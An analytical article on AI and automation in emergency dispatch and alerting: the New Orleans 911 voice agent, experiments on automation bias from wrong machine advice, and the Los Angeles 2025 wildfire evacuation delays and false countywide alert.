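New Orleans uses AI for a much narrower task. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) runs the city's 911 centre. Its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that the centre gets 20 or more calls about each car crash. Someone calling about a heart attack may have to wait behind people reporting the same crash. Fasold estimates the agency is about 40% short of full staffing.

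OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First* (2023) announced the tool, made by the software company Carbyne, months before its introduction. But callers are not told that they are talking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

In August 2026, a newspaper headline stated that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human. The agency objected, and the newspaper corrected the story. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out how the tool works:

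1. Someone has already reported a crash, and the agency has notified responders.
2. All call-takers are busy when another call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash.
3. The voice agent tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.
4. If the caller gives any answer other than "yes", in any language, the call returns to the queue for a human call-taker.
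5. If the caller says yes, the agent explains that the agency knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells the others that they may hang up.

Government Technology's article instead says that every call from within 200 metres goes straight to the agent. This matters because the agent would then sometimes take calls that an available person could have answered, whereas under the agency's rule it takes calls that would otherwise have to wait. The agency's version is probably right, since Fasold also gave it in the radio interview and in a separate written statement.

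The rule does not guarantee that a caller with another emergency reaches a person at once. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) describes an immediate transfer to a human dispatcher, but the agency says these callers return to the queue, and every call-taker was busy moments earlier. The agency does not specify whether callers keep their place. If they go to the back, the agent's question could delay the people the tool is meant to help.

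### Checks on the voice agent

The main safeguard is that the call goes to a person by default. Silence, confusion or a different emergency all return the caller to the queue. This also answers some objections to automated call-taking. Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former helicopter paramedic, warns in Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026) that AI might take a disguised plea for help literally, as when a domestic violence victim pretends to order a pizza. The New Orleans agent does not have to interpret such a call, because a caller who doesn't say "yes" goes back to the queue.

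Wood also raises a greater danger, that the AI could treat two separate incidents as one. Wood recalls a case in which dispatchers at first assumed that a second call from near an accident was about the same patient, but there had been another crash. In New Orleans, a driver who has just passed a second collision might honestly answer yes when asked about "the accident", particularly if the street name is the same.

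When a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025, the agent answered the first two 911 calls about the attack and then passed them to a person, Fasold said in the newspaper report carried by Government Technology. He said the agency's system classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. It is unclear why the agent answered these calls, because it is only supposed to answer calls near a crash that someone has already reported. Police may have reported the attack by radio, or there may have been an earlier crash nearby. A human call-taker might also have recorded a hit-and-run at first, but the case shows that the agent can end up answering calls about something much worse than a crash.

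Callers who answer "yes" have less protection. Fasold explains that when a caller confirms the crash and hangs up, the agency no longer treats the call as abandoned, so staff do not have to call back. This saves time and spares callers a pointless conversation, but it also removes a chance to discover that someone misunderstood the question. The agency keeps the recording and the caller's details, which help investigators find witnesses but help an injured caller only if someone listens in time.

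The agency says that its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but its public statements give no error rate. Even a low rate could affect many callers. Fasold says that callers reach a human 90% of the time, and in 2023 the agency put its volume at more than a million calls a year. If both figures apply to 911 calls, the agent answers roughly 100,000 a year, or about 270 a day. At that volume, wrongly discouraging one caller in 1,000 would affect about 100 people a year.

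An audit could check this directly, because the agency records the calls. If auditors listened to a random sample of 3,000 and found no such mistake, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. The reason is that if the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

They would sometimes have to compare a call with later reports from the same place, because a recording of someone saying yes does not show which crash that person saw.

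The benefit is also uncertain, though plausible. Fasold estimates that the tool saves call-takers at least two hours a day, or about 27 seconds for each of 270 calls, which is a reasonable length for a duplicate report. The agency has not published how much sooner other callers now reach a person, which would be a better measure.

It is also unclear whether the tool's role will grow. Fasold told Axios that the agency would never risk letting AI handle an emergency in which a mistake could kill someone. But in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold rules out other kinds of 911 calls only "until and unless we can ensure its functionality." The statement does not define what would count as ensuring it.

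### AI on non-emergency lines

Fasold is less worried about 311, the city's line for information and service requests, where an AI agent is due to start answering calls. Fasold told Axios that if the agent makes a mistake, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience." That is reasonable for a caller asking about city services, and about half of the city's 311 calls are requests for information.

This is less true of non-emergency lines that also take reports for police and fire services. Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, use AI agents on such lines. During a storm, Snohomish County's line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours, and the agent flagged 149 of them (about 6%) as possible emergencies for people to handle, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. This suggests that the agent can identify urgent callers under heavy load,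 but the figure excludes any emergencies the agent failed to flag.

### A person who may ignore a prompt, or a rule that decides when a person answers

Seattle has a human in the loop because a transfer requires a dispatcher to act. The New Orleans agent operates without a human in the loop. It hardly has a human on the loop either, because it answers only when every call-taker is busy. Managers control the agent by deciding beforehand which calls it may answer and by conducting audits afterwards, but only the caller can correct it during the call.

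The two arrangements handle the same difficulties differently:

| Difficulty | Seattle | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudges the situation | The dispatcher can ask more questions and ignore the prompt | The caller has to answer something other than yes |
| Staff are overloaded | Dispatchers may accept prompts with less thought | The agent answers more calls, but the rule stays the same |
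| The caller is hard to understand | The prompt may be wrong, and the dispatcher may struggle too | An unclear answer should return the caller to the queue |
| The decision was wrong | The caller may wait for an ambulance whose arrival the city does not track | The caller may hang up, and nobody has to call back |

A dispatcher can notice things that no rule anticipates, such as fear in a caller's voice or an answer that does not fit the rest of the story. But dispatchers differ, as Seattle's referral rates show, and their attention varies during a shift. A fixed rule is easier to test, because staff can make trial calls from near a known crash and check that every answer except "yes" leads to a person. The rule is safe only as long as the task stays simple. It usually takes one question to establish whether a caller is reporting a known crash, but it may take many to establish whether someone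 with stomach pain can safely wait for hours.

Seattle could let dispatchers continue to ignore prompts at their discretion and also adopt a rule that blocks prompts for symptoms such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. Another rule could require a dispatcher to reassess anyone who calls 911 again after a transfer and is still waiting for an ambulance. Neither rule would require more accurate software, and the second would also protect callers who had never triggered a prompt.

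## Experiments in which people receive wrong machine advice

Seattle relies on its dispatchers to ignore wrong prompts, but the Copenhagen trial left open how well people do this. Researchers study the question by giving people advice with mistakes in it and checking their answers.

In most of these experiments, wrong advice makes people less accurate, sometimes less accurate than with no advice. But the size of the effect varies widely, and almost none of the participants were dispatchers.

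### Origins in flight simulators

Automation bias first became known through studies in aviation and healthcare, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*. In the flight simulator studies described in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Holding participants responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Participants also did better when they had learned about it and been encouraged to verify the system's output.

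### Experiments close to dispatch

It is very hard to find experiments that deliberately give wrong machine advice to emergency managers, incident commanders or working dispatchers. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review of research on ambulance and dispatch services, found few prospective evaluations of dispatch tools and mentions only one randomised trial, the one in Copenhagen.

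Other researchers have observed dispatchers at work. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analysed how ambulance dispatchers used a system that assigns vehicles automatically, and found that they used it less in more complex events, which are often the reason services buy such systems. Usage figures alone cannot show whether the dispatchers were right to avoid it. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), an ethnographic study of a centre that sends out critical care teams, identifies three main decisions dispatchers make and describes the first as the most promising for AI support.

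*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment on a choice that dispatchers face. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or contact the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same summary described a white man to some participants and a Black man to others.

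*Just Following AI Orders*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports the results. Without advice, participants showed no bias. When a biased program recommended a response, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the program only attached a descriptive flag to the call, without recommending a response, decisions stayed unbiased.

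This result is a reason to prefer alerts that describe a problem, like Copenhagen's, over prompts that recommend an action, like Seattle's. But the participants in the experiment worked from written summaries and could not question a caller, so the difference between describing a problem and recommending an action may be smaller in a live call.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest in pace to emergency dispatch. In it, 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems judged 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about a minute and a half and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. In six of the cases, a simulated AI system gave a recommendation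 on each question once the report was over, and three of these 12 recommendations were wrong.

Clinicians made more correct decisions with the system's summary and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80). Accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with right recommendations and those with wrong ones. One reason is that in 134 of 408 decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

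Even when clinicians saw the advice, they usually kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. According to the published counts, they abandoned a right answer after a wrong recommendation in only two of 31 decisions, and corrected a wrong answer after a right recommendation in only 15 of 66.

### How much wrong advice lowers accuracy

The effect was much larger in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Of 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, among other studies of AI support for doctors.

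In a Swedish experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. The participants first diagnosed every image without help, then saw the same images again with invented AI probabilities for each diagnosis. The diagnosis with the highest AI probability was wrong for three images.

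| Experiment | Wrong advice | Correct without advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced radiologists | 12 of 40 | Not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Hedman and colleagues, all participants | 3 of 21 | 67% on the images that later had right advice, 41% on the others | 83% | 25% |
| Mastrianni and colleagues, decisions in which the advice appeared in time | 3 of 12 | About 56% | 65% | 51% |

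The eardrum study shows why it matters to measure accuracy without advice. Participants were 58 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, but the three images with wrong advice were also harder. Participants had already scored 26 points lower on them without any advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy on those images by about 16 points, from 41% to 25%. Harder images may also explain some of the drop in the mammography study, but the study has no unaided ratings to show how much.

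Participants in the eardrum study were poor at telling good advice from bad. They gave up a right answer 54% of the time when the advice was wrong, and corrected a wrong answer 51% of the time when the advice was right. Some of these changes had nothing to do with the advice, because participants also gave up 9% of their right answers when the advice agreed with them.

Wrong machine advice can also mislead doctors who have plenty of time and other sources to consult. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others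 scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted the model, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, contradictory advice led them to change their minds about whether the proportion was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That rate understates how often experts gave up a right answer when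 the advice was wrong, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong.

### When an aid helps despite its mistakes

Whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how people respond when it is. If p is the machine's accuracy, then

joint accuracy = p × accuracy under right advice + (1 − p) × accuracy under wrong advice.

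Suppose people are right 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with right advice and 45% of the time with wrong advice. The aid helps only if

0.95p + 0.45(1 − p) > 0.80,

which means that p must be above 70%. A machine that is right 90% of the time raises joint accuracy to 90%, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 75%. A machine with an accuracy of 75% still helps slightly, although it is less accurate than the people using it, because they reject some of its mistakes.

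A tool can mislead people badly when it is wrong and still improve their work overall. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the share of false alarms did not rise in the interim analysis. The trial shows the net effect of a program that is usually right, whereas the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows what can happen when a program is wrong.

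The simple formula can mislead if the machine makes more of its mistakes on harder cases. With the eardrum study's overall accuracy figures (64% alone, 83% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice), the aid would need to be right 67% of the time to break even. But compared with unaided accuracy on the same images, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16 points, so the true break-even point is about 50%. The paper's data are not fully consistent, though, and its breakdown of individual decisions implies 78% accuracy with right advice instead of 83%, which would raise that 50% to about 61%.

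A single accuracy figure is inadequate for rare emergencies because most alerts can be false even if the program classifies nearly every call correctly, as in Copenhagen. A centre should therefore apply the formula separately to calls with and without an alert, and give more weight to a missed cardiac arrest than to an unnecessary ambulance.

### Experience and motivation

Experience seems to protect people only partly from wrong advice. In the mammography study, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, less than half the share for the most experienced. In the eardrum study, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The experienced doctors lost slightly more percentage points but were still more accurate because they had started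 higher.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference among 21 clinicians who used a program to help diagnose autism. When the program was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while those who had finished training were right 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that these figures come from four and six decisions, which are too few to show much about the size of the difference.

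People may also be more careful when the task is part of their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Three studies found automation bias in experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. Experiments with volunteers may therefore exaggerate how often trained dispatchers would follow a wrong prompt.

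Motivated people can still accept wrong machine advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Requiring dispatchers to justify every override in writing adds this kind of extra work.

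### Training and warnings

The planted errors misled doctors in the ChatGPT trial even though they had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Such a course does not make doctors immune, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. More general training in decision-making may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. But the groups differed in many ways besides training, so the difference may not be due to training.

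Training that only makes people suspicious of machine advice could increase underuse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The doctors with access evidently missed much of the benefit the model could offer. *What is Human in Judgment?* concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce aversion to algorithms, and that the two may need different remedies.

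*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on warnings, which cost less than training. Participants classified images of tissue from patients with an invented disease by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system that made systematic mistakes helped them with the first 60 images, and they then classified 25 more alone.

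In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, and another read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. The group that read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and copied fewer of the system's mistakes when classifying images alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced this copying.

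The third experiment included a group that received no AI support. Participants who received support and a warning still made more mistakes than this group, which shows that warnings are not enough to make a poor program harmless. However, the task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so correct advice could help them little, while wrong advice could still mislead them. A warned dispatcher might still benefit from a program that detects things dispatchers miss.

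Whether the system wrongly found the disease or wrongly ruled it out had no significant effect on how often participants followed it. If dispatchers behave the same way, they will be no more careful with prompts like Seattle's than with alerts like Copenhagen's, although a wrong prompt in Seattle can do more harm. But dispatchers may behave differently, because the patients in the experiment were imaginary and dispatchers know what is at stake.

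### Explanations and confidence displays

Experiments give mixed results on whether giving reasons for a recommendation helps people spot bad ones, as it should in theory. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants judged tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, some of which came with written reasons or highlighted passages. Wrong suggestions misled people in every format. Tutors generally relied on wrong suggestions less than the online participants did, but the difference was not significant when the suggestions came with written reasons alone.

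Explanatory data may not protect people from a wrong recommendation, even when the data contradict it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used AI predictions to judge which patients would soon need urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate ones harmed it even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people working with AI. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that explanations occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

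Confidence displays have a similar weakness. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 94 radiographers and radiography students who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI program, then its diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The program's mistakes were genuine, and it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally made participants more accurate, but not when the program was wrong.

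A confidence figure can warn people only if it is lower when the program is wrong. Even then, people may disregard it, as dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland seem to have done with the red and orange marks.

In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots in a simulated emergency had to choose an airport for a diversion. The researchers counted it as overreliance if AI favoured Hanover and a pilot chose it without considering the traffic there. Six, four and three pilots did this in three groups of eight with different AI displays. In a group of eight without AI, one pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With such small groups, only the difference between six and one is unlikely to be due to chance. Many pilots found the display's red highlights hard to ignore, even when they thought the highlighted braking conditions were not critical.

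### Asking for the person's judgement first

People who commit to an answer before they see machine advice can compare the advice with their own answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested the effect of this order in a simulated court, where participants judged defendants' guilt with wrong advice from a supposed AI system. The advice lowered accuracy more when participants saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards.

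However, people who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice also reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues review several studies in which this method made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, and people found such systems less useful. Their own results fit this pattern, although they did not require clinicians to answer first. Judging first is therefore most useful when the program is mediocre, and it can worsen decisions when the program is usually right.

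Asking people to make a judgement before they see the machine's advice takes time. In one of the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first, with about the same accuracy. For a suspected cardiac arrest, withholding the alert until the dispatcher had entered a judgement would delay help for the patients the alert is meant to benefit. In the Swedish queue of less urgent patients, a dispatcher could pick a patient before seeing the ranking, which would add a few seconds.

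### What carries over to a dispatch room

Wrong machine advice would very probably mislead dispatchers too. It has misled doctors, nurses, pilots and students in quite different tasks, and there is no apparent reason why dispatchers would be immune. The size of the effect is less certain, because some differences between dispatch and the experiments would tend to increase it and others would tend to reduce it.

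Most dispatch decisions are faster than those in the ChatGPT trial, where doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests in less than two minutes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Two studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest that hurried people stick with whichever judgement came first. People with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong machine prediction if they saw it first, and less likely to accept the machine's advice if they had already made their own judgement. An early prompt in an emergency call is therefore riskier than a late one if it is wrong, but more useful if it is right.

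Planted errors are also unusually common, making up between 14% and 50% of the advice in the medical experiments, enough for an attentive participant to grow suspicious. A dispatcher who uses a ranking program that is wrong one time in 200 may stop checking it, and experiments with frequent errors would not reveal this. By contrast, dispatchers who see mostly false alerts for rare conditions have more reason for suspicion than the participants in any of these experiments.

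Most of the experiments test bad suggestions rather than missing ones, so they provide little evidence about omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Sánchez reports that in one mammography study, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Copenhagen's program also missed some cardiac arrests, so dispatchers who had come to depend on it could miss them too.

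Participants usually look at images or written cases that stay in front of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models also use written cases instead of live conversation. A dispatcher has to remember what the caller said and may mishear it, which makes wrong advice harder to detect. But a dispatcher can also ask the caller another question, a powerful check that almost none of these experiments allow.

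Long use may have effects that a one-hour experiment misses. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the system's mistakes after they had stopped using it. If dispatchers pick up a program's mistakes over several years, their judgement will become less independent of it, and they will be less able to correct it or take over when it fails.

A dispatch centre could measure much of this without risk to patients by using recorded calls. Suppose 50 dispatchers each handled 100 simulated calls with AI prompts, and two of each dispatcher's prompts were wrong. That would produce 100 responses to wrong prompts, enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often dispatchers follow them. Errors would still be rare enough that dispatchers would not expect them. The simulation would lack real consequences, but the participants, pace and kind of information would match those of real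 dispatch work.

The existing evidence applies less directly to evacuation. An official deciding whether to evacuate a district may have an hour instead of seconds, and may make such a decision only a few times in a career. The studies of time pressure suggest that an official who has accepted an early fire forecast could be slow to abandon it when the wind changes. But the participants in those studies were not experts in their tasks, and experiments on how evacuation officials respond to a wrong forecast are lacking.

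## Los Angeles, January 2025: evacuation orders and a false countywide alert

In January 2025, six wildfires broke out in Los Angeles County within three days. The two worst, the Eaton fire near Altadena and the Palisades fire on the coast, killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings, according to *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), a presentation by McChrystal Group, consultants who reviewed the county's response. The Eaton fire killed 19 of the 31, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena, LAist reports. The county did not order that area to evacuate until 3:25 a.m. on 8 January, nine hours after the fire started and two and a half hours after the first confirmed house fire there.

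On 9 January, an alert intended for one area near a smaller fire went to nearly 10 million people. The people who issued it had chosen the right area but could not see that the software had sent the alert to the whole county. People also decided whom to evacuate in Altadena, but they decided late.

### Who decided, and what the software did

Fire, police and forestry commanders jointly ran the response to the Eaton fire from a command post. Field crews reported what they saw and could suggest zones to evacuate, and the commanders decided which zones should get a warning or an evacuation order. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management at the command post relayed their decisions to the emergency operations centre, where staff wrote and sent the alerts. Los Angeles County (2025) described this process in a letter to Congress.

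The staff used two programs from Genasys. Genasys EVAC is a map of evacuation zones with standard names, so everyone involved uses the same name for the same area. Genasys ALERT sends messages to chosen zones, including through the federal system that reaches mobile phones. Staff had previously drawn each area by hand and moved files between programs, a process the county calls slow and prone to errors. Neither program forecast the fire or recommended an evacuation order.

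According to Los Angeles County's summary of the consultants' findings, the county's written policies contradicted one another about who had the authority to decide on an evacuation.

### The night of the Eaton fire

The fullest timeline comes from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the county commissioned at the fire department's request.

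| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts in Eaton Canyon, east of Lake Avenue |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 6:48 p.m. | The county sends an advisory to 12 zones, including Altadena east of Lake Avenue |
| 7:26 p.m. | The first evacuation orders cover seven zones, five of them in eastern Altadena |
| 9:00 p.m. | Orders cover the zones immediately east of Lake Avenue |
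| 12:55 a.m. | A deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear on the radio that the fire is moving west |
| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reports a whole block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The list of western zones reaches the operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | The county orders 12 western Altadena zones and one neighbouring zone to evacuate |
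| About 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

### Why the order came so late

Citygate Associates found "no failure" by the commanders and concluded that they could not reasonably have requested the order sooner. Without aircraft, they could not see the fire moving west through the mountains. Smoke cut visibility on the ground to perhaps 50 to 75 yards. Between 1 and 2 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 separate building fires, with roughly one new request every two minutes. A security supervisor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had warned the command post of catastrophic consequences if certain laboratory buildings caught fire. Responding to the warning occupied the commanders for about two hours. A satellite program was recording the fire's spread, but the commanders did not have its images.

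Past experience may also have misled the commanders. They treated Lake Avenue as a western boundary partly because a fire in 1993 had moved east, and the Eaton fire did the same at first. Citygate Associates considers this early choice beneficial, but it may also have made the commanders slower to expect the fire to move west, as an early machine forecast might.

But some responders already knew that western Altadena was in danger. Sheriff's deputies asked for help with an evacuation there at 12:55 a.m. and began clearing some of its streets at about 1 a.m., more than two hours before the order. The consultants found that agencies used unconnected systems, had unreliable mobile coverage, and could not share information consistently. The delay therefore seems to have come partly from a failure to combine existing reports, and not only from a lack of them.

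The 3:25 a.m. order came too late for people on the block that was burning at 2:33 a.m. Both reviews point out that the order went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue, but that is a poor test of whether it was timely, because embers and fallen power lines were starting fires far ahead of the front.

Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that the Altadena foothills should evacuate as far west as La Cañada, but the commanders did not recall this. Citygate Associates found text messages, sent just after a six-minute phone call at 11:24 p.m., that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the original review, acknowledges that the messages do not confirm the suggestion. They do not disprove it either,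 since a few words of text cannot show everything the two callers discussed. A log of each suggested zone and the commander's answer would have shown whether the suggestion was made, and might have prompted someone to follow it up that night.

Critics found neither review convincing. Castleman, Ellis and Toohey wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the consultants seemed to downplay how early the fire threatened western Altadena. Evacuation researcher Thomas Cova accepted that conditions were dire but said this did not excuse unclear policies or a lack of training, according to FireRescue1. After the second investigation, alerting specialist Art Botterell called complaints about inadequate intelligence "traditional deflections" (*Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations*, 2026). Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists separate inquiries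 by the state attorney general, the state auditor and the governor's office as unfinished.

### Where the time went

The 150 minutes between the first confirmed house fire in the west and the order divide into three parts:

- 83 minutes until the commanders recognised the threat (12:55 to 2:18 a.m.)
- about 42 minutes to choose the zones and pass the list on (2:18 to 3:00 a.m.)
- about 25 minutes to prepare and send the alert (3:00 to 3:25 a.m.).

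Deciding and sending took 67 minutes, time that planners have to add to the clearance time when they place a decision point. Better alerting software could have shortened the last 25 minutes and perhaps some of the previous 42, but not the first 83, which made up more than half of the delay.

Genasys says its software cut the average time between a request and an alert from 40–60 minutes to six. But Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* reports that a company executive gave 5½ minutes as the average time between the county sending an alert and its arrival on phones, so the six-minute figure may describe delivery alone. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) describes a much smaller improvement, with the time from a decision in the field to a public alert falling from 30–60 minutes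 under the old system to 20–30.

A lawsuit described in Bloomberg Law's *Emergency Alerts Company Sued Over 18 Deaths in LA Fire* (2025) blames Genasys for failing to warn western Altadena in time. The official timelines suggest that Genasys was not at fault for most of the night. According to the extract Los Angeles County published from the consultants' review, the emergency management office received no instruction to send any alert for the Eaton fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m.

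### The alert of 9 January

The Kenneth fire was burning near the San Fernando Valley on the afternoon of 9 January, and the county wanted to warn people nearby to prepare to leave. The accounts by the county, the company and a congressional inquiry agree on most of what followed:

1. Staff selected the correct area in Genasys ALERT and sent the message at 3:56 p.m.
2. The shape marking that area did not reach the federal channel for mobile phones. Genasys says that its other channels kept the correct area.
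3. Without a shape, the alert defaulted to the whole county.
4. The software did not warn the staff that the shape was missing. The county says it knows of nothing on the screen that looked wrong while they wrote and sent the message.
5. The staff discovered the mistake when the public received the alert. They cancelled it within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

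Cancelling an alert stops further deliveries but does not help people who have already read it. The message also did not clearly identify the area it covered, so recipients could not easily tell that it was not meant for them. Many were already frightened after two days of fires.

*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the false alert to a software failure. Genasys denies this and blames a network disruption that interrupted data transfer. The company had earlier traced the problem to one version of its user interface, and its chief executive, Richard Danforth, told shareholders, "Is it our software? I don't know." Nobody has managed to reproduce the error.

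Genasys ALERT had a design fault. It allowed a message with no target area to go to everyone without requiring confirmation, when it could have refused to send it. A network fault may well have removed the target area, but networks often fail during disasters, and alerting software should be built for that.

### What the sender could not see

County staff had a similar problem two days earlier, on 7 January. They selected several zones, but the software sent the alert to only one of them, according to *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused* (Kofsky, 2025), an ABC News report based on county emails. An emergency official wrote to Genasys that the map showed two zones as targets while PBS Warn, a public broadcasters' feed of federal alerts, showed one launch. Staff worked around the fault by sending a separate alert for each zone. The county later told Congress that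 it had issued dozens of phone alerts "without incident" during the fires, which is hard to reconcile with these emails.

An alert that reaches too few people is more dangerous than one that reaches too many. It is also harder to notice, because residents who receive nothing do not know to report it, while millions of people can report an alert they should not have received. The staff noticed the problem on 7 January because they compared their own screen with an outside feed.

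After the false alert, some phones kept receiving old messages, and for days the people legally responsible for the alerts could not say with confidence what the public was receiving. One coordinator texted a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise." The county first attributed the repeats to phone masts regaining power. The congressional inquiry instead blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message numbers, which would help phones recognise duplicates.

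The process formally had a human in the loop, because a trained person had to choose the area and press send before anything went out. But the software transmitted something different from what that person had approved on the screen. More careful staff would not have prevented the error. Staff needed to see independent information, such as the target area and the estimated number of recipients as the federal system had received them, both before the alert went out and afterwards.

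### What has changed since

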